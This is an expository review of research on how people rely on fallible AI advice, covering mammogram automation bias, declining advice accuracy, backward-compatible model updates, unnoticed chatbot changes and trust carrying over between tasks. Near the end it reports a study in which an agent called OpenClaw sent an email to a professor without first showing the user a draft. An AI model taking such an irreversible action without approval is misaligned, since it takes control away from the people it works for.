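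The inexperienced readers seem to have followed right and wrong suggestions at similar rates. They agreed with about 80% of the right suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, they chose the correct category only 20% of the time, so they agreed with at most 80% of the wrong suggestions (fewer if they sometimes picked a wrong category that the AI didn't suggest). The very experienced readers agreed with 82% of the right suggestions and at most 55% of the wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent.

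If these rates hold for the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions in the second set, the inexperienced readers got about 62% of that set right, compared with the 70% they would have got by copying every suggestion. They overruled the AI fairly often, but too often when it was right. The very experienced readers got about 71%, barely better than copying, though the exact figure doesn't mean much with five people in that group.

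This experiment is often cited as proof that radiologists defer to AI, and it probably does show that. It is weaker evidence that reliance carries over from earlier cases. Every reader saw ten correct suggestions first, so we don't know whether readers who had met errors from the beginning would have done better. All 27 readers also had suggestions throughout, so there are no scores for the same mammograms without suggestions, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder.

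A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include readings without AI. Nine readers rated brain scans with and without software that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. For the falsely marked scans, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. This supports the pattern by experience and fits the calculation above, in which someone good at the task can use their own judgement as a check.

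Experience may protect mammogram readers less when the AI misses a cancer than when it raises a false alarm, since a miss gives them no warning to question. In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% overall and 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that readers also spent less time looking at those cases. In an editorial on the study, reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser noted that experienced readers handled false alarms well but tended to be misled when the AI missed a cancer.

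Clauser also warned that radiologists who are used to an AI performing well might overlook a change in its accuracy. She recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. This would remove most of the difficulties in the tally, because the hospital would know the correct answers and the date of the last good test. A hospital could also keep track of 67 cases more easily than one radiologist working from memory. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release on the Dratsch study, mentions showing radiologists the AI's confidence as another safeguard, but this works only if the AI isn't confidently wrong.

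### Advice that got worse and then recovered

The most direct test of declining AI accuracy is *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), a study from Paderborn University. In it, 131 people sorted 216 images into two categories, first alone and then, on another day, with advice from a mock-up AI. In one version, the images were geometric forms, and a hidden rule determined whether each was type A or type B. In the other, participants had to tell real photographs from AI-generated pictures. The researchers ran each version once in a laboratory and once online, making four sub-experiments.

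The researchers divided the advised session into nine blocks of 24 images. The advice had a 90% chance of being right in the first three blocks. This fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three, and returned to 90% for the last three. They introduced the errors at random, so the AI's wrong answers weren't concentrated on the images that people found hard. This avoids much of the problem with accidental agreement in the defendant experiments.

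Peters and Scharlau scored people with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from which answer they lean towards. For the real-or-fake task, let *h* be the share of fakes that a person calls fake (the hit rate), and *f* the share of real photographs that they call fake (the false alarm rate). The theory describes both with two numbers:

*h* = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) and *f* = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

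Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. The number *d′* measures how well the person tells fakes from real photographs, and *c* measures how reluctant they are to say "fake". Someone who is guessing has a *d′* of 0. Solving for *d′* gives Φ⁻¹(*h*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*).

Someone with a *d′* of 2 and no bias toward either answer catches 84% of fakes and wrongly calls 16% of real photographs fake, so they are right 84% of the time. Someone with the same *d′* who is reluctant to call anything fake (*c* = 0.5) catches 69% of fakes and wrongly calls 7% of real photographs fake, so they are right 81% of the time. The two are equally good at telling fakes from real photographs, even though their accuracy differs.

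Peters and Scharlau subtracted each person's *d′* when working alone from their *d′* with advice, separately for right and wrong advice. Someone who follows the AI indiscriminately will gain from right advice and lose from wrong advice, while someone who relies on it appropriately will gain from right advice and stay near zero with wrong advice. Each participant saw only about 44 wrong pieces of advice, so individual scores on those are uncertain. The researchers therefore used a Bayesian model that estimates a range for each *d′* and treats each participant as a draw from a common group distribution, so that each person's estimate also uses data from the others.

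People came much closer to following the advice indiscriminately. Among those given neutral instructions, *d′* rose by 1.5 with right advice and fell by 0.68 with wrong advice. Part of the gain probably came from practice, because people were sorting the same images for the second time. No group repeated the task without advice, so the effect of practice can't be separated from the effect of the advice.

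| Phase | Advice right | *d′* with neutral instructions | Accuracy for someone with no lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | 90% | 2.0 | 84% |
| During the decline | 75%, 60%, 45% | 1.3 | 74% |
| After the recovery | 90% | 2.0 | 84% |

Participants' accuracy seems to have dropped in the middle of the session because they received more bad advice while treating it much as they had before. Over the whole session, they gave the AI's answer 85.5% of the time when it was right and 45.2% when it was wrong. At those rates, they would have been right on about 82% of images while the advice was 90% accurate, and on about 73% during the decline. Their actual accuracy was close to these figures.

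This habit lowered their overall accuracy only slightly. By the published counts, participants were right on 66% of images alone and 79% with advice, and the advice itself was right on 80%. Someone who followed the advice except in the two blocks where it was less accurate than participants alone would have scored about 83%. Noticing the decline would therefore have gained only about 3 points, and participants had no results to help them notice it.

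### Whether trust rose or fell

Participants also rated how much they trusted and distrusted the advice on a seven-point scale, after blocks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. It's unclear which way the ratings moved after the decline, because Peters and Scharlau write in the abstract that trust rose and distrust fell, but in the results, discussion and conclusion that trust fell and distrust rose.

The numbers in Peters and Scharlau's regression tables fit the abstract. The relevant comparison is between the third rating, made just after the 60% and 45% blocks, and the first two. Under the researchers' stated weights, a positive number means a higher third rating, and the numbers are +0.17 for trust and −0.14 for distrust. However, a fall in trust would be the more natural result, and it's what the researchers predicted. Settling whether trust rose or fell would require reanalysing the data, which they have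 posted online. Until then, the study isn't reliable evidence that trust rises when an AI gets worse, or that it falls.

In both versions, the ratings did not change substantially after the 75% block, only after the two worse ones. This is about what we would expect from the tally, since even an observer who saw every outcome would need about 32 cases to detect a fall from 90% to 75%, and the block had 24. The ratings did not return to their starting point in either version when the advice improved, although people's performance did. Participants' feelings about the AI had no visible effect on how well they did with its advice.

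### An instruction to stay sceptical

Before the advised session, Peters and Scharlau told about half of the participants that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes, and that they should use its classifications. They told the rest the same facts but emphasized that the AI's errors could be very obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

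The instruction appears to have had almost no effect. The researchers expected the sceptical group to do better, but its *d′* rose by 0.85, against 0.89 for the neutral group, and the ranges around the two estimates overlap. The sceptical group was right on 79.2% of images and the neutral group on 79.4%. One of the four sub-experiments, with geometric forms in the laboratory, even showed a benefit. The researchers nevertheless conclude in the abstract that the instruction made performance worse.

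The sceptical instruction had little effect beyond making people slightly more reluctant to accept any advice. The sceptical group accepted 44.2% of wrong advice, compared with 46.0% in the neutral group, but it also accepted less of the right advice, 85.1% compared with 85.9%. Since four in five pieces of advice were right, the smaller drop in accepting right advice did more harm overall than the larger drop in accepting wrong advice did good. The instruction would have helped overall if the advice had been wrong more than about 30% of the time, as it was in the 60% and 45% blocks. But participants got the instruction before they started, when the AI was most accurate, and nothing told them when to apply it.

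## A system update that changes where the AI makes mistakes

An update that makes an AI more accurate can still mislead someone who learned to work with the old version. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting it and takes the wrong action for some of them.

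### Learning where Marvin fails

To study this, the researchers built CAJA, an online game in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers inspect boxes on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommends labeling each box defective or not. The worker can accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which always finds the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. Marvin starts out 80% accurate, so a worker who accepts every recommendation breaks even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To earn money, workers have to learn which recommendations to accept.

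Workers can't get better at the inspection itself, because the game assigns the correct labels at random. But Marvin's mistakes follow a rule based on features the worker can see; for example, it might fail on blue squares. The game shows the result after every box, so workers can learn the rule. Someone who has learned it will compute the answer for blue squares, accept Marvin's answer for the rest, and earn 3.2 cents a box on average.

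Workers find the rule by trial and error. In other experiments with the same game, the researchers traced the choices of one worker whose Marvin failed on small circles. The worker learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and later made a mistake on a red one again before treating all small circles alike. Most of the wrong decisions came in the first 45 of 100 rounds. Workers did much worse when the rule was loose, and barely improved over 100 rounds when Marvin failed on 85% of the boxes that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't.

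### An update halfway through

In the update experiment, each worker judged 150 boxes. For three groups, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% at the 75th box. The first group got a compatible update, which introduced no new mistakes. For example, if Marvin had failed on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. The second group got an incompatible update, and Marvin began to fail on boxes it used to get right. In the third group, Marvin became more accurate but kept the same rule for when it failed. A fourth group got no update, for comparison.

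The compatible update raised workers' scores, but workers who got the incompatible update scored lower than those who still had the old, less accurate Marvin. Bansal and colleagues attribute the lower scores to workers having to relearn where Marvin failed.

The paper reports that scores levelled off as workers learned the first rule, dropped after the update, and then levelled off again. It doesn't give the number of boxes workers needed to relearn, but scores had settled by the end, so it was fewer than 75. At 85% accuracy, Marvin makes about 11 mistakes in 75 boxes.

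The payoffs made it hard for workers to recover their losses before the game ended. With perfect knowledge of the new rule, a worker would earn 3.4 cents a box instead of 3.2, or 15 cents more over the last 75 boxes. Accepting one wrong recommendation costs 16 cents, more than the whole gain. A worker who accepted three while relearning would need 240 boxes to make up the loss. Over a few thousand boxes, the update might well have raised workers' earnings.

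Workers who never relearned would have earned much less after the update. Suppose all of Marvin's new mistakes fell outside the old rule, and a worker kept computing the blue squares and accepting everything else. In 100 boxes, they would accept 65 right recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and earn 20 cents in total, compared with 320 before the update. Accepting every recommendation would earn them 100 cents.

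The experiment had a learning phase and a comparison group that saw no change, but no group started with the new Marvin. The new rule combined three features instead of two, and the researchers say that rules with fewer features are easier to learn. Some of the drop may therefore have come from the new rule being harder to learn, rather than from habits learned with the old rule.

### Counting what an update breaks

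The compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the updated version also gets right. A score of 1 means the update introduces no new mistakes on those cases.

Suppose the old system is right on 80 cases out of 100. The person knows which 20 it gets wrong, and checks and corrects them, so the team gets all 100 right. The new system is right on 88 cases but gets 8 of the original 80 wrong. It is still right on 72 of those 80, so its compatibility is 72/80, or 90%. The table shows what happens if the person doesn't change their habits.

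| Cases | Old system | New system | What the person does | Team's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Right | Right | Accepts | 72 |
| 8 | Right | Wrong | Accepts | 0 |
| 16 | Wrong | Right | Checks | 16 |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Checks | 4 |
| 100 | 80 right | 88 right | | 92 |

The update raises the AI's accuracy by 8 points but lowers the team's by 8. This assumes the person's checks are always right, as the compute button is in the game. If the checks were right only nine times in ten, the team's accuracy would fall from 98 to 90, the same loss, because the person checks the same 20 cases before and after the update.

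The team's loss is the old system's accuracy times the share of its successes that the update broke (80 × 0.1 = 8 points), regardless of the new system's accuracy. If the new version had solved all 20 of the old failures and scored 92 by itself, the team would still score 92, because the person ignores the AI on the cases that improved. To benefit from the actual update, the person has to find out where the new system fails. They could then check 12 cases instead of 20 and score 100 again.

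A mistake in an area where the AI never used to fail is a much clearer sign of change than a gradual drop in overall accuracy. In the example, one accepted answer in ten is now wrong, so a person who sees the results has only about a 12% chance of accepting 20 answers without finding a mistake. That person still has to work out which cases have changed, and some users may never see the results.

An update can also have a high compatibility score and still create a serious problem. In the doctor's case, the old version was right on 95 patients in 100 and the new one is wrong on only 2, so compatibility is at least 93/95, or about 98%. But if one patient in five is elderly and both mistakes fall on them, the software is now wrong about one elderly patient in ten.

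Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user if the new version is right wherever that user trusted the old version and it was right. A new mistake on a patient whom the doctor would have assessed herself doesn't break local compatibility, but it does lower the compatibility score. Developers with many users usually can't track when each one trusts the system, so the researchers use the score as a practical substitute.

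### Penalising new mistakes

The researchers then measured how compatible ordinary updates are. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They did this 500 times with logistic regression and with a small neural network, and averaged the results. The table gives each classifier's area under the ROC curve, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

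| Classifier | Task | First version | Second version | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Hospital deaths | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Hospital deaths | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

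Every update improved the classifier's ranking, but each updated version got wrong at least 24% of the cases the old version had gotten right. The worst of these results probably exaggerate the problem for mature products. An update that gets 60% of those cases wrong can match the old version's accuracy only if the old version was right on at most 62.5% of all cases. If the old system is already 95% accurate, a better replacement can't get nearly that large a share wrong.

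To reduce new mistakes, Bansal and colleagues changed what the classifier learns to minimise. The usual loss for a training example, *L*, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. They added a penalty, which they call dissonance:

*L*c = *L* + λ*D*

*D* equals *L* if the old version got the example right, and 0 if it didn't, so examples the old version got right count 1 + λ times in training. With λ = 1, if the new version gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61 on an example the old version got wrong and 3.22 on one it got right.

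Raising λ makes the new version more compatible but eventually less accurate. On all three datasets, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, while further gains reduced it considerably more. Training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well because the old version was less accurate and its confidence was unreliable.

No people used these retrained classifiers. In the game, the researchers wrote Marvin's mistakes by hand and compared updates that broke something with updates that broke nothing. So the experiments don't show how much a move from 70% to 85% compatibility, for example, would help a real user. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, a follow-up from 2020, fits the penalty to individual users, but these users were also simulated. One of its tests treated family roles in a dataset as users, and the best version of the method improved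 the trade-off by about 60% for "wife" but 4% for "own-child".

Developers could instead tell users what has changed. Bansal and colleagues doubt this would always be practical, because updates may be frequent and the changes hard to summarise in terms people understand. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a summary by members of the same team, nevertheless recommends explaining the changes when compatibility would reduce accuracy too much.

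### Whether people notice

Users can adjust to an update only if they know about it. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people search for other photographs of soldiers from the American Civil War. In each of eight searches, the software randomly used either a Microsoft face-recognition model from 2017 or one from 2021. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model had changed.

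Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about what guessing would give. They said it had changed in 57% of the cases where it had and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't. Yet they rated the newer model as more accurate (34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100), so they reacted to better results without recognising the switch.

Participants identified 62.6% of the correct matches in the newer model's results and 56.1% of those in the older model's, which Mohanty and colleagues call a minimal improvement. These figures leave out matches that never appeared in the results. In the researchers' own benchmark, the newer model found 76% of all matches and the older one 54%. Multiplying each model's two percentages suggests that people found very roughly 48% of all matches with the newer model and 30% with the older one. People can therefore gain a lot from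 an update they don't notice, at least when their job is to look through results rather than remember where the AI fails.

The model could change with every search, so participants had little chance to form habits around either one. A second study followed ten regular users of a site for identifying such photographs. They knew that a new model was available and could switch back to the old one. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. They disagreed about how the models differed. One thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another trusted the old one to use a wider range of features.

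People may also assume an update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked participants to correct the moves of a software agent that collects coloured balls on a grid and avoids lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system proposed a new version of the agent, which could be better or worse. Participants tended to assume their feedback had helped, even though the researchers had told them the new version could be worse.

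Some participants saw the old and new versions side by side on the board where the versions' scores differed most. They were significantly better at telling whether the update had helped than participants who saw no demonstration or who watched both versions on the same board as before or a random one. This is a promising way to explain an update without a written summary. But choosing that board required a rule for scoring how well each version played, and developers often have no such rule for a general-purpose assistant.

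### When the AI is a chatbot

Chatbots can change without much warning. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' answers to identical prompts day by day. In late September 2026, the researchers' account with the French company Mistral moved to a new version of its app. The most visible sign of the switch was that the app's incognito mode had become "Temporary chat", but the chatbot's judgements also became more cautious in a single step. On five of the eight measures, every daily result after the switch fell outside the range of the earlier results. The study had no human participants, and a change in political judgements doesn't show that the chatbot became more or less accurate.

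People who know they are using a new model may return to experimenting. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined chat logs from 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their wording of requests had become quite stable by their last sessions with the old model, but in their first sessions with GPT-4 it varied about as much as a newcomer's. This suggests that people don't simply carry over old habits, though they chose when to switch and may have switched because they had a new kind of task. People can also try new prompts while believing the answers as readily as before.

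Other recent studies look at what users say about updates. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examines Keep4o, a campaign by users who wanted to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o. It argues that people develop stable ways of using a model, so a replacement with similar abilities may be less useful to them at first, and average performance can hide which users are worse off. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) found that Reddit users treated new releases as changes to a familiar system and its reliability, and recommends keeping established models available during a transition. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matched reviews of the app Character AI to the version available when people wrote them, but didn't follow individual users across versions. People who post about an update have usually noticed it, so these sources miss the users whom a silent change would mislead.

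None of these studies measured how often people accepted a chatbot's right and wrong answers before and after an update, so they don't test whether the 2019 result holds for language models. It may not transfer easily, because Marvin's mistakes followed a simple rule and workers saw the outcome of every decision, while a chatbot's mistakes can rarely be predicted from two visible features. People who never learned exactly where the old model failed would have less knowledge that an update could make outdated, but they would also find it harder to learn where the new one fails.

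A researcher measuring a chatbot's compatibility would also need to account for answers that vary between attempts. If a model gets each question right on 90% of attempts, running it twice gives a compatibility score of 90% with itself, the same as the update in the worked example. Comparing the old model with itself first would show how much of the shortfall from 100% is due to the update.

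## One assistant used for several tasks, and one system's errors held against others

Someone who has just had a chatbot correct an essay can then ask it to plan a holiday. They know the task is different, but they don't know how much they can infer about its planning from its corrections. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on what people expect in this situation.

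### Thirty questions, three tasks

The 240 participants, adults in the United States, answered ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures. The same AI assistant was available for all three tasks. Its answers were scripted to be correct on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel problems and 90% of the picture questions. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the six possible task orders.

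On every question, participants chose either to answer it themselves or to let the AI answer. They chose before seeing the AI's answer, so unlike the radiologists in the mammogram study, they couldn't check it for mistakes and had to rely on what they believed about the AI and themselves. A screen then showed the correct answer and the AI's answer, so they learned about the AI even when they hadn't used it.

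Before each task and after every question, participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

### Learning at half speed

Biswas and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule would require. If *m* is the current belief, the ideal step after the *t*th result in a task is

(*f* − *m*) / (*n*₀ + *t*)

where *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The number *n*₀ measures how firmly the person held their starting belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier results. Someone who starts at 70% with an *n*₀ of 10 should drop by 6.4 points if the first answer is wrong (−0.70/11) and rise by 2.7 if it is right (0.30/11).

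To estimate *n*₀, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. The gap between the two replies should be 1/(*n*₀ + 1). Replies of 73% and 64% are 9 points apart, which implies an *n*₀ of about 10.

People moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. The slope of actual steps on ideal steps was 0.52 in the strictest analysis and 0.47 to 0.49 in the looser ones. Suppose someone starts out expecting the AI to be right 70% of the time, with an *n*₀ of 10, and then sees it get three out of ten right. Bayes' rule would lower their estimate to 50%, but half-sized steps would leave it at 60%, twice the AI's accuracy on those ten.

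Some of this slowness probably comes from measurement error. The strictest analysis excluded people whose hypothetical answers failed quality checks, for example because they would have trusted the AI less after a success. It kept only 3,430 updates from 7,200 trials. The remaining estimates of *n*₀ are probably noisy too, and noise in a predictor usually biases a regression slope towards zero.

### What people took to the next task

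To measure carry-over, the researchers predicted each person's belief at the start of their second and third tasks:

starting belief = *β* × (belief at the end of the previous task) + task + position + person

The "task" term accounts for people expecting more of an AI on some tasks than on others, "position" for whether the task was their second or third, and "person" for some people giving higher ratings in general. The coefficient *β* measures the carry-over. If it were 0, what people concluded about the AI in one task would have no bearing on what they expected in the next. If it were 1, a 10-point difference in belief after one task would become a 10-point difference in expectations for the next.

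The estimate was 0.296 (standard error 0.043), and a simpler regression without the person term gave 0.432. So if one person finished the grammar task expecting the AI to be right 40% of the time and another expected 60%, the second person's expectation at the start of the travel task would be about 6 to 9 points higher than the first's.

People didn't foresee which tasks the AI would do badly. It was three times as accurate on pictures as on grammar, but among people with the same belief at the end of the previous task, starting beliefs differed by less than 3 points across the three tasks. This result comes from a version of the regression that also controlled for AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking.

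### Remembered results or general optimism

The coefficient of 0.296 could reflect something other than experience. People who are optimistic about AI in general, or who tend to use the upper end of the scale, will give high ratings both at the end of one task and at the start of the next. The person term only partly removes this effect, because the model assumes that a person's general optimism is unrelated to their belief at the end of the previous task. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting belief 8.4 points higher.

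An appendix includes a stricter test that compares each person only with themselves. It checks whether people who ended one task with a higher belief than usual also started the next with a higher belief than usual. Here the carry-over fell to 0.041 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

That test, however, makes the estimate too low. Suppose someone happens to start their second task with an unusually high belief. Because people learn slowly, they will probably also finish that task with a high belief, which becomes the predictor for their third task. The earlier comparison then has a high starting belief and the later one has a high predictor, which creates a negative relationship even if real carry-over is positive. With only two observations per person, the error could be large.

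The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task gives better evidence, because the order of the tasks was random. According to another appendix, each extra point of accuracy in the previous task raised the starting belief in the next by 0.088 points. Someone who had just seen the AI get nine out of ten right started the next task expecting its accuracy to be about 5 points higher than someone who had seen it get three out of ten right (0.088 × 60 = 5.3, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8). So experience carries over, but the effect is small.

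When the researchers included both the AI's actual accuracy and people's previous belief in the same regression, accuracy added almost nothing (0.018, not significant). They take this to mean that people take the AI's performance into account only through the impression it leaves. The AI's record could still have affected later expectations, since it would do so almost only by changing what people believe.

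The 5-point effect also fits the main estimate reasonably well. If people learned at half the Bayesian speed, their beliefs after the 90% and 30% tasks would have differed by about 20, 15 or 10 points with an *n*₀ of 5, 10 or 20, respectively, the values the researchers assumed for people whose own answers were unusable. A 5.3-point difference in the next starting belief would then be a carry-over of 0.26, 0.35 or 0.53. The true carry-over is therefore probably nearer 0.3 than 0.04, though this calculation depends on several assumptions.

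### Should a rational user start afresh?

Biswas and colleagues treat a coefficient of 0 as the rational benchmark because the tasks are unrelated and the AI's accuracy differs between them. They describe the carry-over they found as a departure from Bayesian rationality.

A rational user should start afresh only if one task says nothing about another, and that isn't true of AI systems in general. Some systems are better than others at most things. Suppose that systems differ in overall quality with variance *A*, and that a single system's accuracy differs between tasks with variance *B*. Accuracy on any one task then has variance *A* + *B*, and two tasks done by the same system share only the part due to overall quality, so their covariance is *A*. The best weight to put on a perfectly known earlier task is the covariance divided by the variance:

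*A* / (*A* + *B*)

For example, suppose that AI systems are right 70% of the time on average, that overall quality varies between systems with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that accuracy varies between tasks within a system with a standard deviation of 15 points. Then *A* is 100, *B* is 225 and the weight is 0.31. Someone who learns that their assistant is 90% accurate at one task should expect 76% at the next (70 + 0.31 × 20). Expecting 70% would ignore useful information, and expecting 90% would be much too optimistic.

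The formula gives a weight of 0.296 when *A* is 0.42 of *B*, so the carry-over in the main analysis would be exactly right if overall quality varied a little under half as much as performance between tasks. The 0.432 from the simpler regression would be right if *A* were 0.76 of *B*. A weight of 0 is right only if *A* is 0, meaning that all systems are equally good overall and differ only in their strengths. The experiment doesn't measure *A* or *B* for real AI systems, so it can't show that people carry over too much.

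The same weight applies when people have seen only ten results, if their belief is a sensible estimate of the AI's accuracy on the earlier task. The weight on the raw score should be lower, because the score includes luck. For an AI that is right 60% of the time, chance alone gives the score on ten questions a standard deviation of about 15 points, or a variance of 240. With the example's numbers, the right weight on the raw score is therefore 100/(100 + 225 + 240), or 0.18. The participants' weight was 0.088, about half what it should have been by this standard, probably because they learned too slowly from the results.

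Within the experiment, carry-over did mislead people. There was only one AI, so *A* was 0. After the 90% task, people moved on to a task where the AI was right either 30% or 60% of the time, for an average of 45%. After the 30% task, the average was 75%. Each extra point of accuracy in one task therefore predicted half a point less in the next, so the best weight was −0.5. But participants could have known this only if they knew the study's design.

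### One accuracy level for each task

The AI's accuracy was always 30% on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, so anyone who moved from its most accurate task to its least accurate also moved from pictures to grammar. If people who had just answered picture questions expected more of the AI, the reason might be either its high accuracy or the fact that recognising things in pictures is an impressive skill.

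The researchers defend this design by arguing that each person must experience several accuracy levels for carry-over to be measured. They could have met that requirement and still separated task from accuracy by rotating the levels between people, so that one group had a 90% accurate AI for grammar and a 30% accurate one for pictures. They chose levels that match the order of difficulty language models show on benchmarks, which makes the experiment more realistic but harder to interpret.

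The grammar task was also odd because participants judged only whether each sentence was correct, so an AI that was right 30% of the time did worse than a coin toss. A person who noticed this could have scored 70% by reversing the AI's answers, if they had been able to see them in time. Few real assistants fail like this, and people may react to such failures differently than to ordinary unreliability.

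The experiment includes an untrained control group, which most studies of carry-over lack. A third of participants, for example, started with grammar and had not seen the AI before. But the carry-over regression leaves out first tasks, so it doesn't compare these participants' starting beliefs with those of people who had just seen the AI do well on pictures.

### From belief to reliance

Participants with a higher opinion of the AI let it answer more often. In the main regression, a 10-point higher opinion multiplied the odds of handing over the question by 1.2, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. Among people with the same opinion of the AI, 10 points more confidence in their own ability would lower a 50% chance to about 46%.

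Seeing the AI score 90% rather than 30% on one task raised people's starting belief about it on the next task by about 5 points. That increase would raise a 50% chance of delegating to about 52%, if changing someone's belief affects reliance as much as the difference between believers and sceptics suggests. The experiment can't establish this because the researchers didn't assign beliefs at random.

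The preregistered hypothesis about delegation mentions beliefs from the previous task, but the regression uses the belief reported just before each question. So the experiment doesn't directly test whether a good record in one task makes people delegate more in the next.

### Trusting an agent to read files but not to send email

Another study seems to point the other way. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files, send messages and run commands on a computer. Each student completed five everyday tasks with it and rated it from 1 to 5 on several scales after each one.

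| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the task rather than to the agent. All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without showing them a draft, though most thought the email was adequate or good. The researchers call this delegation regret, or unhappiness that the agent acted at all, whatever the quality of its work.

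But the students rated the agent after each task, when they already knew what it had done. Biswas and colleagues found carry-over in ratings people gave before they had seen anything. Someone could carry expectations from the file search into the email task, then lower their rating when the agent sent a message without asking. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may just reflect a worse result.

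Trust in the other four tasks was almost identical, between 3.80 and 3.95, as we would expect if students had a general opinion of the agent and departed from it only when something bothered them. The effect of the bad experience doesn't seem to have lasted, since trust was back at 3.95 on the next task. We can't be sure that nothing carried over, because the study had no group that did the internship comparison without first seeing the agent send an email, and its procedure doesn't mention varying the order of the tasks.

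Pochampally and colleagues suggest that expectations about competence may carry over to new tasks while preferences about control stay specific to each task. This seems plausible, because an agent's good writing is some evidence that it can plan a schedule but very little evidence about whether it will ask before sending something. The researchers also caution that the email task differed from the others in several ways at once, including that the email reached another person and couldn't be undone, so the study can't show which difference made it stand out.

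### Similar tasks share more

The weight *A*/(*A* + *B*) treats all tasks as equally related. In practice, skill at correcting grammar probably predicts skill at rewriting a paragraph better than it predicts skill at reading a map. The formula can allow for this if we split the variation between tasks, *B*, into a part that similar tasks share and a part unique to each task. In the earlier example, if tasks of the same kind share 150 of the 225, the weight for two such tasks rises to (100 + 150)/325, or 0.77, while for tasks of different kinds it stays at 0.31.

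Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether trust in a machine carries over from one task to another. They showed 32 participants a real robot doing household jobs and, in a separate experiment, a self-driving car in a virtual-reality simulator. The robot's jobs involved either picking up objects or moving around a room, and the car's involved either parking or dealing with traffic. Participants first sorted the jobs by kind and difficulty. Before and after watching the machine succeed at two jobs from one group or fail at both, they rated how much they trusted it to do three other jobs.

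People's trust changed significantly more for jobs of the same kind as those they had watched than for jobs of another kind. After the household demonstrations, trust in a new job differed from trust in the job they had seen by an average of 0.28 points on a seven-point scale when the new job was of the same kind, and by 1.78 points when it was of another kind.

Soh and colleagues also report that trust changed significantly even for jobs of another kind, but their test can't show this. They measured change as the absolute difference between two ratings, which is positive whether a rating rises or falls. The average change would therefore be above zero even if ratings varied only at random. The comparison between kinds of job avoids this problem if random variation is about equal for both.

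After seeing the car do something hard, people trusted it with easier jobs, but seeing it do something easy didn't reassure them much about harder ones. The distances in trust were 1.25 points for an easier job and 2.43 for a harder one. The household results showed the same pattern, although the paper's text swaps the two averages. After failures, the pattern seemed to reverse, with distrust spreading more readily to harder jobs, but this was not significant.

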